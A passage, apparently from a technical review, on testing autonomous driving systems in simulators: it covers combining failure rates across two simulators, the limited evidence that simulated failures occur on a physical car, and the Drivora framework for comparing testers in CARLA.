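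3. For each group of similar roads, the method multiplies the two failure rates.

If the car fails on 80% of the roads in a group in one simulator and 50% in the other, the combined score is 0.4. If it never fails in one simulator, the score is zero, however often it fails in the other. This scoring removes many false alarms but can hide a real failure that only one simulator can reproduce.

The experiment used two versions of each of three lane-keeping networks, one trained on simulated images and the other on images converted to look real. In four of the six cases, the combined score correlated better with failure rates in the twin than either sibling's own rate did. The improvement was usually small, and the combined correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.71. In one case, the pair did worse than either sibling alone. The main benefit is protection against picking the worse simulator, since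 a tester without a twin can't tell in advance which one that is.

An archive could likewise accept a violation only if it occurs in two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests that tests on which simulators agree should also be less flaky. But two simulators can give the same wrong result if they leave out the same thing.

The evidence that simulated violations would also occur on a physical vehicle is weaker. Biagiola and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that three networks produced statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles in the real Donkey Car and its digital twin. Similar distributions of steering angles do not guarantee failures on the same roads, and a small car on a track without traffic provides no evidence about collisions with pedestrians or other vehicles. The SAMOTA and MORLOT experiments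 and the MORLOT replication used only CARLA, so they don't show how many of their violations would occur on a real road.

### A common framework for comparing testers

Dependence on one simulator also makes testers hard to compare. DeepCollision was built for LGSVL, which has not been maintained since 2022, so comparing it with MORLOT on the same driving system would first require moving one of them to another simulator. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) describes the same problem for two other testers, AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor.

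Drivora connects 12 driving systems and five testing methods to CARLA. The systems include modular and end-to-end designs, and some use vision-language models, which process images and text. All the testing methods describe scenarios in the same format, which specifies the routes and start times of vehicles and pedestrians, the obstacles, the weather and the timing of traffic lights. A researcher can therefore run several testing methods on one driving system, or one method on several systems, without rebuilding the connection each time.

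Drivora can also run many simulations in parallel, and its throughput grows almost in proportion to the number of simulators. With enough hardware, ten reruns of a suspicious scenario would take little longer than one. It can also put several cars driven by the same system into one scenario. In one demonstration, three such cars blocked each other at a junction, a failure that a test with only one such car could not reveal. In another, a system based on a vision-language model mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign and stayed still.

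Cheng and colleagues have published only demonstrations so far, but they plan to compare testers systematically and to add reinforcement learning, which MORLOT and DeepCollision would need. A comparison in Drivora would remove differences between simulators, but every result would still depend on CARLA, including any errors in how it detects collisions.
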